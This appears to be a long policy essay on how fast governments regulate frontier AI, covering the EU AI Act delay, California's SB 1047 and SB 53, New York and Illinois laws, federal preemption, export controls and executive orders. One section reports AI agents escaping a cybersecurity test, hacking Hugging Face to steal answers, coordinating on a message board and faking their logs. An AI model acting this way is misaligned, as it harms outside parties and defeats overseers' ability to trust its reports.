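The case for calling the delay a retreat rests on the order of events. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause or grace period, but four months later the Commission proposed a delay. The American government had been complaining about European technology rules all year. Civil-society groups warned that the delay could seriously weaken AI governance, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU's Digital Omnibus Threatens to Push AI Act Compliance Past August 2026*, a post on an anonymous technology site. The delay also rewarded companies that had waited, at the expense of those that had spent money to be ready on time. Industry experts do much of the drafting in standards committees, so companies can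 gain from delays in work they help do.

The missing standards justify some delay, regardless of company lobbying. But the Commission already knew in July 2025 that the standards were late, so its change of mind within four months looks at least partly political. FoxxeLabs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027* reports that the November proposal tied the new deadline to the availability of standards. The final law instead has fixed dates, which legislators would have had little reason to insist on if they wanted the duties to disappear quietly.

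The postponement changes little for frontier developers, because the duties on general-purpose models stayed in place. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause. The amendment's speed is more relevant to whether regulation can keep pace. It took less than eight months from proposal to signature, compared with almost 38 for the original Act. The EU can evidently change its AI law within a year when governments and companies both want the change, though in this case they mainly agreed on a delay. If the standards are still missing in late 2027, companies will ask for another extension and will be able to cite this one as a precedent.

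## State laws and the federal attempts to override them

Three American states have enacted laws on frontier AI, while Congress has enacted none. California enacted the first in September 2025, followed by New York that December and Illinois in mid-2026. Over the same period, the White House and some members of Congress tried to override state AI laws, at first without a federal law to replace them.

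### Why some states move faster

California has several advantages over Congress. Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation?* (2024) notes that Democrats hold the governorship and large majorities in both houses, so partisan gridlock is rare. The state has often passed technology laws before anyone else, including a broad privacy act. It was home to 32 of the 50 companies on Forbes' list of top AI firms, and its economy produces about 14.5% of American output. A developer can hardly avoid a California law by leaving the state, especially if the law covers everyone who does business there.

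Procedure also helps, since most bills need only a simple majority in each house, with nothing like the US Senate's 60-vote rule. The legislature must finish by a fixed date in late summer, and the governor then has about a month to sign or veto the bills it has passed. In 2026 the governor's deadline was 30 September (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). Committees can still kill bills quietly, but leaders who want a bill passed have to schedule it before the session ends.

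Fixed legislative calendars can delay state laws. The Texas legislature normally meets for 140 days every two years, so a problem that appears in July of an odd-numbered year may wait eighteen months for a hearing. In California, one-party control makes bills easier to pass, but the governor's veto is then the main obstacle, and the legislature has not overridden one in more than four decades.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

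State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers to test their largest models for dangerous capabilities and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In an unusual step, eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom to oppose the state bill, calling its concerns "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

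Newsom's main objection was that the bill judged models by size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics had similarly warned that the compute threshold might come to cover routine models and miss small ones that developers had trained more efficiently. But Newsom rejected the view that California should wait for a catastrophe or leave regulation to Washington, and he appointed a group of experts to advise on a replacement.

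Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. The report recommended requiring developers to disclose more about risks and incidents, and setting thresholds that officials could update or replace. It did not endorse any particular bill.

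Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*), before the group had made its recommendations, and later reworked the bill to follow them. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). SB 53 had a decision time of 265 days and an implementation time of 94 days, but the whole process took about 23 months from the introduction of SB 1047.

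An analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes both bills. The differences are large:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations and $100 million in training cost | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Release | Banned if the model posed an unreasonable risk | Allowed, with a published summary of risk assessments |
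| Full shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Required | Optional |
| Cloud providers | Must check customers who could train large models | No duties |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected, but not contractors |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |
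| Changing the scope | A state board, by regulation | The legislature, with yearly advice from officials |

For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the highest penalty for a first offence fell from $100 million to $1 million. Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 partly because a law on AI has to adapt, but he then signed a law that has the same compute threshold and is harder to update (last row).

SB 53 also became weaker on its way through the legislature. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators removed three provisions listed by the committee: an audit requirement that would have started in 2030, a maximum penalty of $10 million, and a power for the attorney general to adjust which developers the law covered. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The last major amendments went into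 print less than a week before the committee's hearing on 11 September, and its staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The final votes were 57–7 in the Assembly and 29–8 in the Senate.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts most duties on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it protects its models from theft. It must review the framework every year and justify any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses.

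Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. This is the part of SB 53 most likely to shorten recognition time, because officials can learn of a risk before the model is on sale. But the developer writes the summary, and the act doesn't give the office power to test the model.

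SB 53 sets no standard for a framework's contents. A developer must follow whatever it has written, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely, since a detailed promise is easier to break. The $1 million penalty is also small, at 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, which the law defines narrowly. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law sets the same high threshold for catastrophe as the FRONTIER Act. The only other reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

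### The Hugging Face attack and the first lawsuit

The law's first serious test came in its first year. In June and July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test exploited a software flaw to get onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. According to Mission Local's summary of the investigation by METR and the safety group Redwood Research, around 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had set up, and about 700 joined the attack. Some agents faked parts of their activity logs.

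Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Nobody had died, and a September 2025 amendment had limited several categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

Whether the deception category applies is more debatable. It excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, but this test was designed to measure hacking skill, and the agents falsified their logs anyway. The state would still have had to find that the episode materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, which seems at least arguable given that 700 agents attacked another company. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, complained at the hearing of a more basic problem: "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying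 with SB 53."

Attorney General Rob Bonta moved faster than the reporting system. He announced a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). California sued OpenAI in November, about four months after the attack, which it blamed on the company's lack of safeguards (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)). SB 53 does not prohibit the attack as such, so a claim under it would have to show that OpenAI broke its own framework, misled the public or failed to make a required filing. Bonta can also use much older laws, such as California's ban on unfair business practices, which have no compute threshold.

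Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That is plausible, because the bill's reporting requirement covered models that acted on their own in ways that increased the risk of serious harm, even if no one was hurt. Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an incentive to say so, but a former OpenAI employee made a similar judgment, estimating that SB 1047 would have advanced state policy by about two years. Rinehart, however, had expected the bill to fail in court, in which case it would have required no reports in 2026 either.

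OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). On 7 December, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 to do so, with the Assembly's speaker as co-author. In *RTFB* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks the bill would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been from the start. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that lawmakers also want to place independent safety auditors inside the leading companies. This would go further than the audits they gave up in 2025. If AB 1 passes in September 2027, it would not normally take effect until 1 January 2028, almost thirteen months after its introduction, unless two thirds of each house agree to treat it as urgent.

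### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed much the same path. Its sponsors introduced it in March 2025 and the legislature passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it in the new year, a common bargain in New York known as a chapter amendment. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, about 22 months after the bill's introduction.

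The changes brought RAISE close to SB 53. CSIS reports that early versions required outside evaluation and protected whistleblowers, but the final text does neither. The first version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, plus some cheaper models distilled from them, meaning trained on their outputs. Legislators probably added distilled models because of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose inexpensive model startled the industry in January 2025. The final version drops distillation and uses the $500 million revenue test instead. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

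New York kept a stricter deadline than California, giving developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a safety incident. Its law also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Illinois's SB 315 copies its 15-day and 24-hour deadlines but also requires third-party evaluation, a requirement that California and New York had both considered and dropped. Similar bills are pending in Michigan and Massachusetts.

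### Whether the states keep pace

The state laws came quickly by the standards of Congress, but not compared with the technology. Time horizons grew from about five minutes to more than two hours between the introduction of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53. At today's rate, they would double almost six times in the 23 months between the first bill's introduction and the first legal duties taking effect.

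The laws passed quickly largely because they mainly require companies to publish safety practices that most of them already had. CSIS finds that the heaviest state proposals failed and that the ones close to industry practice became law. The laws may also cover few developers. CSIS cites Epoch AI's estimates that only three models had passed 10²⁶ training operations by May 2026, one from OpenAI and two from xAI. Developers rarely disclose their training computation, so that count is probably too low, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whom the laws cover.

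AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a reasonable case that mandatory transparency is the right first step, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, describes the law as a response to the evidence dilemma because it makes companies produce evidence that later laws can use. The study adds that California must still make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, the state's limited access to that information looks like the law's central weakness. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the year's most informative accident, and the public learned the details because OpenAI released them and let in investigators on its own terms.

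Colorado has fared worse. In May 2024, its legislators passed a law to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The bill went from introduction to signature in only 37 days, far faster than SB 53. But Governor Jared Polis signed it with open reservations and asked for changes before it took effect on 1 February 2026. Legislators failed to agree on any in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session that August they postponed the law to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law, so the strictest duties never applied to anyone. The new law takes effect in January 2027, more than two and a half years after Polis signed the original.

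Colorado had a harder task than California. Its law covered AI developers as well as thousands of employers, lenders and other businesses that use AI, and many of them objected. The frontier laws affect only a few rich companies. Even so, Colorado's case shows that the date of signature is a poor measure of a state's speed. Its decision time was among the shortest for any major AI law, but delays in implementation used up most of the time saved.

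### Attempts to override the state laws

Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, became a live issue for AI in 2025. Since then its supporters have tried several routes:

| Date | Measure | State laws affected | Federal replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in a budget bill | Most laws regulating AI | None |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Laws the administration considers "onerous" | None yet; it asks for a federal bill |
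| March 2026 | White House recommendations to Congress | Burdensome laws, existing and future | A light-touch national law |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Laws on AI development, for three years | Duties for frontier developers |

The House approved the moratorium on state AI regulation in May 2025 as part of President Trump's main tax and spending bill. As a budget bill, it needed only a simple majority in the Senate rather than the usual 60 votes. Ted Cruz's Senate version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money to satisfy the chamber's limits on what such bills may contain. Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the House version. After Cruz's compromise with Marsha Blackburn collapsed, the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the proposal had no chance.

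SB 53 became a leading target in Washington as soon as Newsom signed it, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. Republican leaders tried and failed to put preemption into the annual defence bill late in 2025. On 11 December Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. The order also threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with such laws, and criticised Colorado's law by name.

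The order can't repeal a state law. Only Congress, or an agency using power Congress has given it, can preempt one, so the task force has to persuade judges that a state law conflicts with an existing federal statute or the Constitution. Developers must comply with the state law until the task force succeeds. The order did not stop New York, where Hochul signed the RAISE Act within ten days, or Illinois the following year. It may have made other legislators more cautious, but that is difficult to measure. Local opposition was enough to cause Colorado's first delay, which came before the order.

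In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would preempt burdensome state laws. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's leaked bill would also override some state laws. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and California can let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule instead.

### The case for one national rule

The most common argument for preemption is the cost of compliance. States have introduced hundreds of AI bills, and a company that sells nationwide must follow every one that passes. This is a reasonable objection to laws like Colorado's, which would have applied to small firms with no legal department. It is a weak objection to the frontier laws, because their main burdens fall on companies with at least $500 million in revenue, which can meet the reporting rules with documents they mostly publish already.

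Conflicting duties would be a stronger ground, but so far the frontier laws differ without contradicting each other. A developer that reports an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline, and one that hires an auditor to comply with Illinois law breaks no law elsewhere. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, and KPMG (2026) thinks the three laws could become a national standard in practice. A contradiction could still arise if two states required opposite things of a model's answers. Brookings pointed out that Texas and Florida legislate on technology from a conservative point of view.

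Under a constitutional doctrine called the dormant commerce clause, courts can also strike down a state law that excessively burdens trade between states, even if Congress has not legislated on the matter. Critics say California's rules govern work done elsewhere. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raise most of those pigs. That ruling makes SB 53 harder to challenge, particularly because much of the work it regulates takes place in California.

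A better argument for overriding state laws is that if developers apply California's rules nationwide, voters in Ohio live under a law made by legislators they cannot vote out. States also lack powers that matter for frontier AI, such as control over chip exports and most dealings with foreign governments. Ro Khanna, a Californian Democrat in Congress who opposed SB 1047, said after the Hugging Face attack that regulation belonged at the federal level.

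Opponents of preemption reply that there is no federal law to defer to. The moratorium would have removed state rules and put nothing in their place for ten years, long enough for time horizons to double thirty times if the current pace somehow lasted. This objection is decisive against the moratorium and carries some weight against the executive order, but it doesn't apply to a bill like the FRONTIER Act, which contains its own duties. The dispute over that kind of bill is whether the federal duties are strong enough and whether states should be allowed to exceed them.

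State laws can also make a federal law harder to pass. In 2022 a national privacy bill had support from both parties, and some analysts thought it was stronger overall than California's own privacy law. Californians in Congress, including Speaker Nancy Pelosi, feared it would weaken their state's protections, and the bill expired. Brookings cites this as a warning for AI. As more states adopt frontier laws, more members of Congress will have a state law to defend.

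Even a federal law with strong duties could leave a gap if it cancelled state laws on the day the president signed it. The duties that the cyber reporting law of 2022 set for hospitals and other operators have still not taken effect. If the same happened with frontier AI, SB 53 would stop applying to developers years before its federal replacement took effect. Congress could prevent this with one sentence delaying preemption of each state duty until the matching federal duty is enforceable.

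## Executive orders, export controls and other fast federal action

A president can act on AI without waiting for Congress, because earlier Congresses passed laws that let the executive branch act within days. They did not have frontier models in mind, so each power reaches only part of what a developer does:

| Power | What it legally reaches | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The work of federal agencies | Any president can revoke it |
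| Defense Production Act (1950) | Information from companies, and priority for defence orders | The president withdraws the demand, or Congress lets the act lapse |
| Emergency economic powers | Transactions that involve foreigners | After a year, unless the president renews the emergency |
| Export controls | Sending goods, software or technology abroad or to foreigners | The Commerce Department lifts them |
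| Federal purchasing | Companies that want government business | The agency changes its terms |
| Informal request | Anyone willing to comply | The company refuses, or officials drop it |

Courts can also strike down most of these actions. Export controls are the quickest way to bind a company, partly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts them from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. The Commerce Department can therefore usually act without a comment period, and opponents have fewer grounds to sue.

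None of these powers lets the government license the release of an AI model inside the United States. A president who wants to control releases has to stretch one of them or get the companies to cooperate.

### The October 2023 order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The 36-page order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), gave agencies more than a hundred tasks, most due within a year.

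Nearly all the order's tasks were for the government, but one applied to frontier developers. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require reports on large training runs, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting them. The requirement applied above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers had to disclose their training plans, how they protected their models' weights, and the results of their safety tests. They could still train and release any model, as long as they reported this information.

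The White House announced in January 2024 that agencies had finished every task due within 90 days, and in October 2024 that they had completed more than a hundred tasks on schedule. These were the administration's own assessments, and some "completed" tasks were only first steps. Commerce, for example, collected its first reports through a survey. It did not propose a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports until September 2024, and it never finalized that rule. A companion rule, also proposed but never finalized, would have required cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models.

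Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office and 448 days after it was issued. This also ended the reporting duty, which would have needed a separate repeal if it had been made a final rule. The testing centre now called CAISI, which Commerce had set up to carry out much of the order, survived. So did the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which California wrote into SB 53, a state law that a president cannot revoke.

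### From Mythos Preview to the June 2026 order

Trump issued his own order on frontier models after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In mid-May, 32 House members from both parties wrote to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). They wanted more defenders to have access to such models, and asked whether the government could help software companies check and patch the flaws the models were finding. They also wrote that when important capabilities appear, agencies "must be able to recognize them and respond quickly".

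Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, roughly two months after the Mythos announcement, which is longer than an executive order requires. Axios reported that officials disagreed and that Trump's trip to China was taking up their time. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that Trump then postponed a signing ceremony in late May because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead.

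The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary procedure. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out these steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks and protects codes, assesses a model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark. Its director decides whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model".
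2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under another clause, the section cannot be read to authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only because it could help design a pathogen would not qualify.

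Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days of vetting come before a model's release to trusted partners. PBS misread the procedure as vetting for up to a month before public release. The order does not define "trusted partners" or set a date for public release, so the government and a developer could agree to keep a model within a small group indefinitely. The article adds that the original plan reportedly gave officials 90 days, and that the cut to 30 helped win over the industry.

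The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several gaps in a voluntary scheme: a major developer could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new funding. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more favorable, arguing that a mandatory system would first need a government benchmark for dangerous capability. That seems right, provided a later government can use the benchmark and Congress gives it the power to act on the results.

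### The export-control letter of 12 June

On 10 June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the order should go further. He wanted mandatory testing and a legal power to block or reverse the release of models that fail it, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*.

Two days later the government blocked two newly released Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, without any such law. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one firm needs a licence for particular exports. According to Reuters, which saw a copy of the letter, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

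The letter applied to every foreigner, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Under export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology on American soil counts as an export. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including American customers.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, explains why the legal basis was new. The letter cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about military intelligence users. To apply them, Commerce had to take several steps it had never taken before:

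- It treated a model itself as controlled technology. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce, covered only model weights.
- It treated remote access as an export. Three advisory opinions on Commerce's own website, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, took the opposite view, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department this very power.
- It used a rule tied to specific countries to justify a requirement covering all of them.

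Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the fear of misuse some factual basis. But even a real danger does not give the department more authority than the statute grants, and after Loper Bright a judge would not have had to defer to the department's reading of that statute. Within weeks, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress, among them Jay Obernolte, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice process that the statute sets for emerging technologies, whether other models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

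Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House hearing in July that no other department had reviewed the letter because the procedure did not require it, S&P Global (2026) reported. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive raised concerns about the models' safeguards with the White House beforehand. Kessler would not confirm or deny this, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the government made its own assessments of frontier models and that CAISI was responsible for them.

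On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5. A letter of 30 June lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after they started, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access the next day. Lifting the controls left little for a court to undo in the customer's lawsuit, so the department can still use its reading of the law to issue another letter.

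### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI was due to launch GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it opened the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step and the strongest path to wider availability, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced the change on social media as "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch, so the request had delayed it by about twelve days.

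Meanwhile, the agencies finished the voluntary framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July, one day before the deadline. The public knows this only because of a lawsuit. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the text in August and sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published the framework (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

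The two sides agreed in September on which documents the government would look for, but the administration then declined to produce them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, officials withheld all 30 records they had found, which came to 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index that came with the letter. The records are the framework, a draft executive order from May, and 28 messages sent to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September. The government identified the draft order as the record dealing with its legal authority. The messages name trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials cited national security, confidential business information and presidential privilege, among other grounds.

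Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them, and attackers could use a list of partners to learn who had which tools. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that officials could publish the capability thresholds that trigger a review and keep the tests themselves classified. Hardware export rules already set public limits on processor speed. Developers would then know in advance whether the framework covers their next model.

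### Whether this amounts to licensing

A licensing system makes a company get permission before it acts. Adam Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the administration had built one by August, even though its own order ruled it out. He makes the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and continues it in Lawfare, a legal publication. Conner concedes that no single step created a licence. But the June controls showed that the government could take a model off the market, and OpenAI knew this when officials asked it to hold back GPT-5.6 two weeks later. OpenAI then waited for approval before the full launch. On this argument, the request was voluntary in name only, because the government had just punished a competitor.

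People on the right reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the day GPT-5.6 came out, described the order as a disguised and involuntary preapproval system. Kessler's testimony also supports this conclusion. When Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew Commerce had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The emails withheld in October also suggest that officials were still clearing partners in mid-September, well after GPT-5.6 came out.

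But one good objection is that a developer that released a covered model without telling anyone would have broken no known rule, whereas a company that ignores a licensing law commits an offence. The government would have to find a statute to use against the developer, and the one it used in June might not hold up in court. Just Security similarly argues that the order could not lawfully have created a mandatory system, because it cites no specific statute.

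OpenAI also had its own reasons to cooperate. Just Security argues that large developers gain from such arrangements because being among the trusted companies gives them influence over the rules and keeps smaller rivals out. That would make the framework closer to a partnership than a licence. OpenAI would have complied in June whether it acted from fear or self-interest, so its compliance can't show which mattered more.

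The third difference, which counts against the administration, is that an ordinary licence has published criteria, a deadline for a decision and a right of appeal, and its holder can rely on it. OpenAI's green light did not protect the company from a later letter. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), the October Lawfare article, lists unanswered questions that include which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. "Licensing in practice" fairly describes what OpenAI went through in the summer of 2026, but it is too generous to the system as a whole, since developers bear the burden of a licence without its safeguards.

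### The call for self-policing

By autumn the White House was moving the other way. After the heads of the leading developers asked for a slowdown in September, administration officials were sceptical of both regulation and the companies' motives. *The AI industry's contradictions take center stage in Washington, Silicon Valley* (Curi and Fried, 2026) summarises the officials' view that the industry should regulate itself if it is alarmed.

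On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution" and the signatories' promises "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

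The Biden White House had collected similar promises from seven companies in July 2023, including outside testing before release. The federal government is thus back where it was before the first executive order, but the models are now much more capable. *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*, an Associated Press report published by KQED, describes the delight of founders and investors at San Francisco's Tech Week.

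The accord could still gain some legal force indirectly. A company that writes the promised audits into the framework it publishes under SB 53 would have to carry them out. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive consumers about their practices. In both cases, enforcement depends on how precisely a company words its promise.

Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, argues that self-regulation has failed and that government testing is still voluntary and not rigorous enough. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't really judge its rigour. Her point about resources is easier to check. She puts the budget of CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, at about $10 million a year, compared with $2.1 billion for federal oversight of drugs.

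### The request on cryptography research

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The agency wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with NSA staff. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found.

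On 5 December the companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They announced no pause, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models helping to develop new attacks. They seem to have agreed to part of what the agency wanted, though they may have agreed to more in private. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, supported careful disclosure but argued against slowing research, since nobody can assume that a discovery will stay in one country or a few labs.

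The NSA tried this before, when it worried in the late 1970s that university cryptographers would publish methods that foreign governments could use. It had no clear power to stop them. In 1981 a panel of academics and officials recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication. Some did, but many ignored the recommendation, and public research went on to produce much of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The agency is more likely to succeed in 2026 because it needs to persuade only two companies instead of a whole academic field.

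Whether such requests count as regulation depends mainly on what happens to a company that refuses. American courts apply a similar test when the government pressures private companies over speech. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade but may not coerce. The GPT-5.6 request came close to coercion, given what had just happened to Anthropic. The September accord carried no visible threat. The cryptography request falls somewhere between the two, because officials made no public threat but both companies know what happened in June.

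An informal request from officials, such as a phone call, can work as regulation for the company that receives it. It does not end the legal lag, because it creates no enforceable rule. Courts cannot hold the next developer to it, and a new company has no way to look up what officials asked of the last one.

### Scheuerman on speed and executive power

The political theorist William Scheuerman predicted much of this pattern in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004). He starts from an old assumption about the separation of powers, that legislatures make general rules for the future and need time to deliberate, courts judge what has already happened, and the executive deals with the present. Alexander Hamilton defended a single president in 1788 by arguing that one person could act with "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch".

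The arrangement works if the world changes slowly enough for a general rule to stay useful. As technology and the economy speed up, statutes go out of date sooner. Legislators respond by passing vague laws that leave the choices to officials, or by granting emergency powers that they rarely take back. Power therefore moves to the executive even if nobody sets out to seize it. Scheuerman does not welcome this shift, and doubts that quick executive decisions are better.

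The first half of 2026 fits the thesis well. In 2018 Congress added "emerging and foundational technologies" to the export law without defining the phrase, and eight years later one official used it to shut down two models in a day. The 32 House members who wanted action on Mythos wrote to the White House, although they were legislators themselves. The 60 withheld pages are an example of what Hamilton called "secrecy."

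The idea that speed shifts power to the executive fits the autumn less well. By that logic, the September warnings should have produced more executive action, since they concerned an even faster technology. Instead, Trump told the companies to police themselves. Acceleration may explain why the decision was Trump's to make, but it can't explain what he decided. Some of the power also went to the companies, which know the most about their models and now negotiate directly with the agencies that test them. And California's legislature passed SB 53 while Congress was stuck, so being a legislature doesn't fully explain Congress's inaction.

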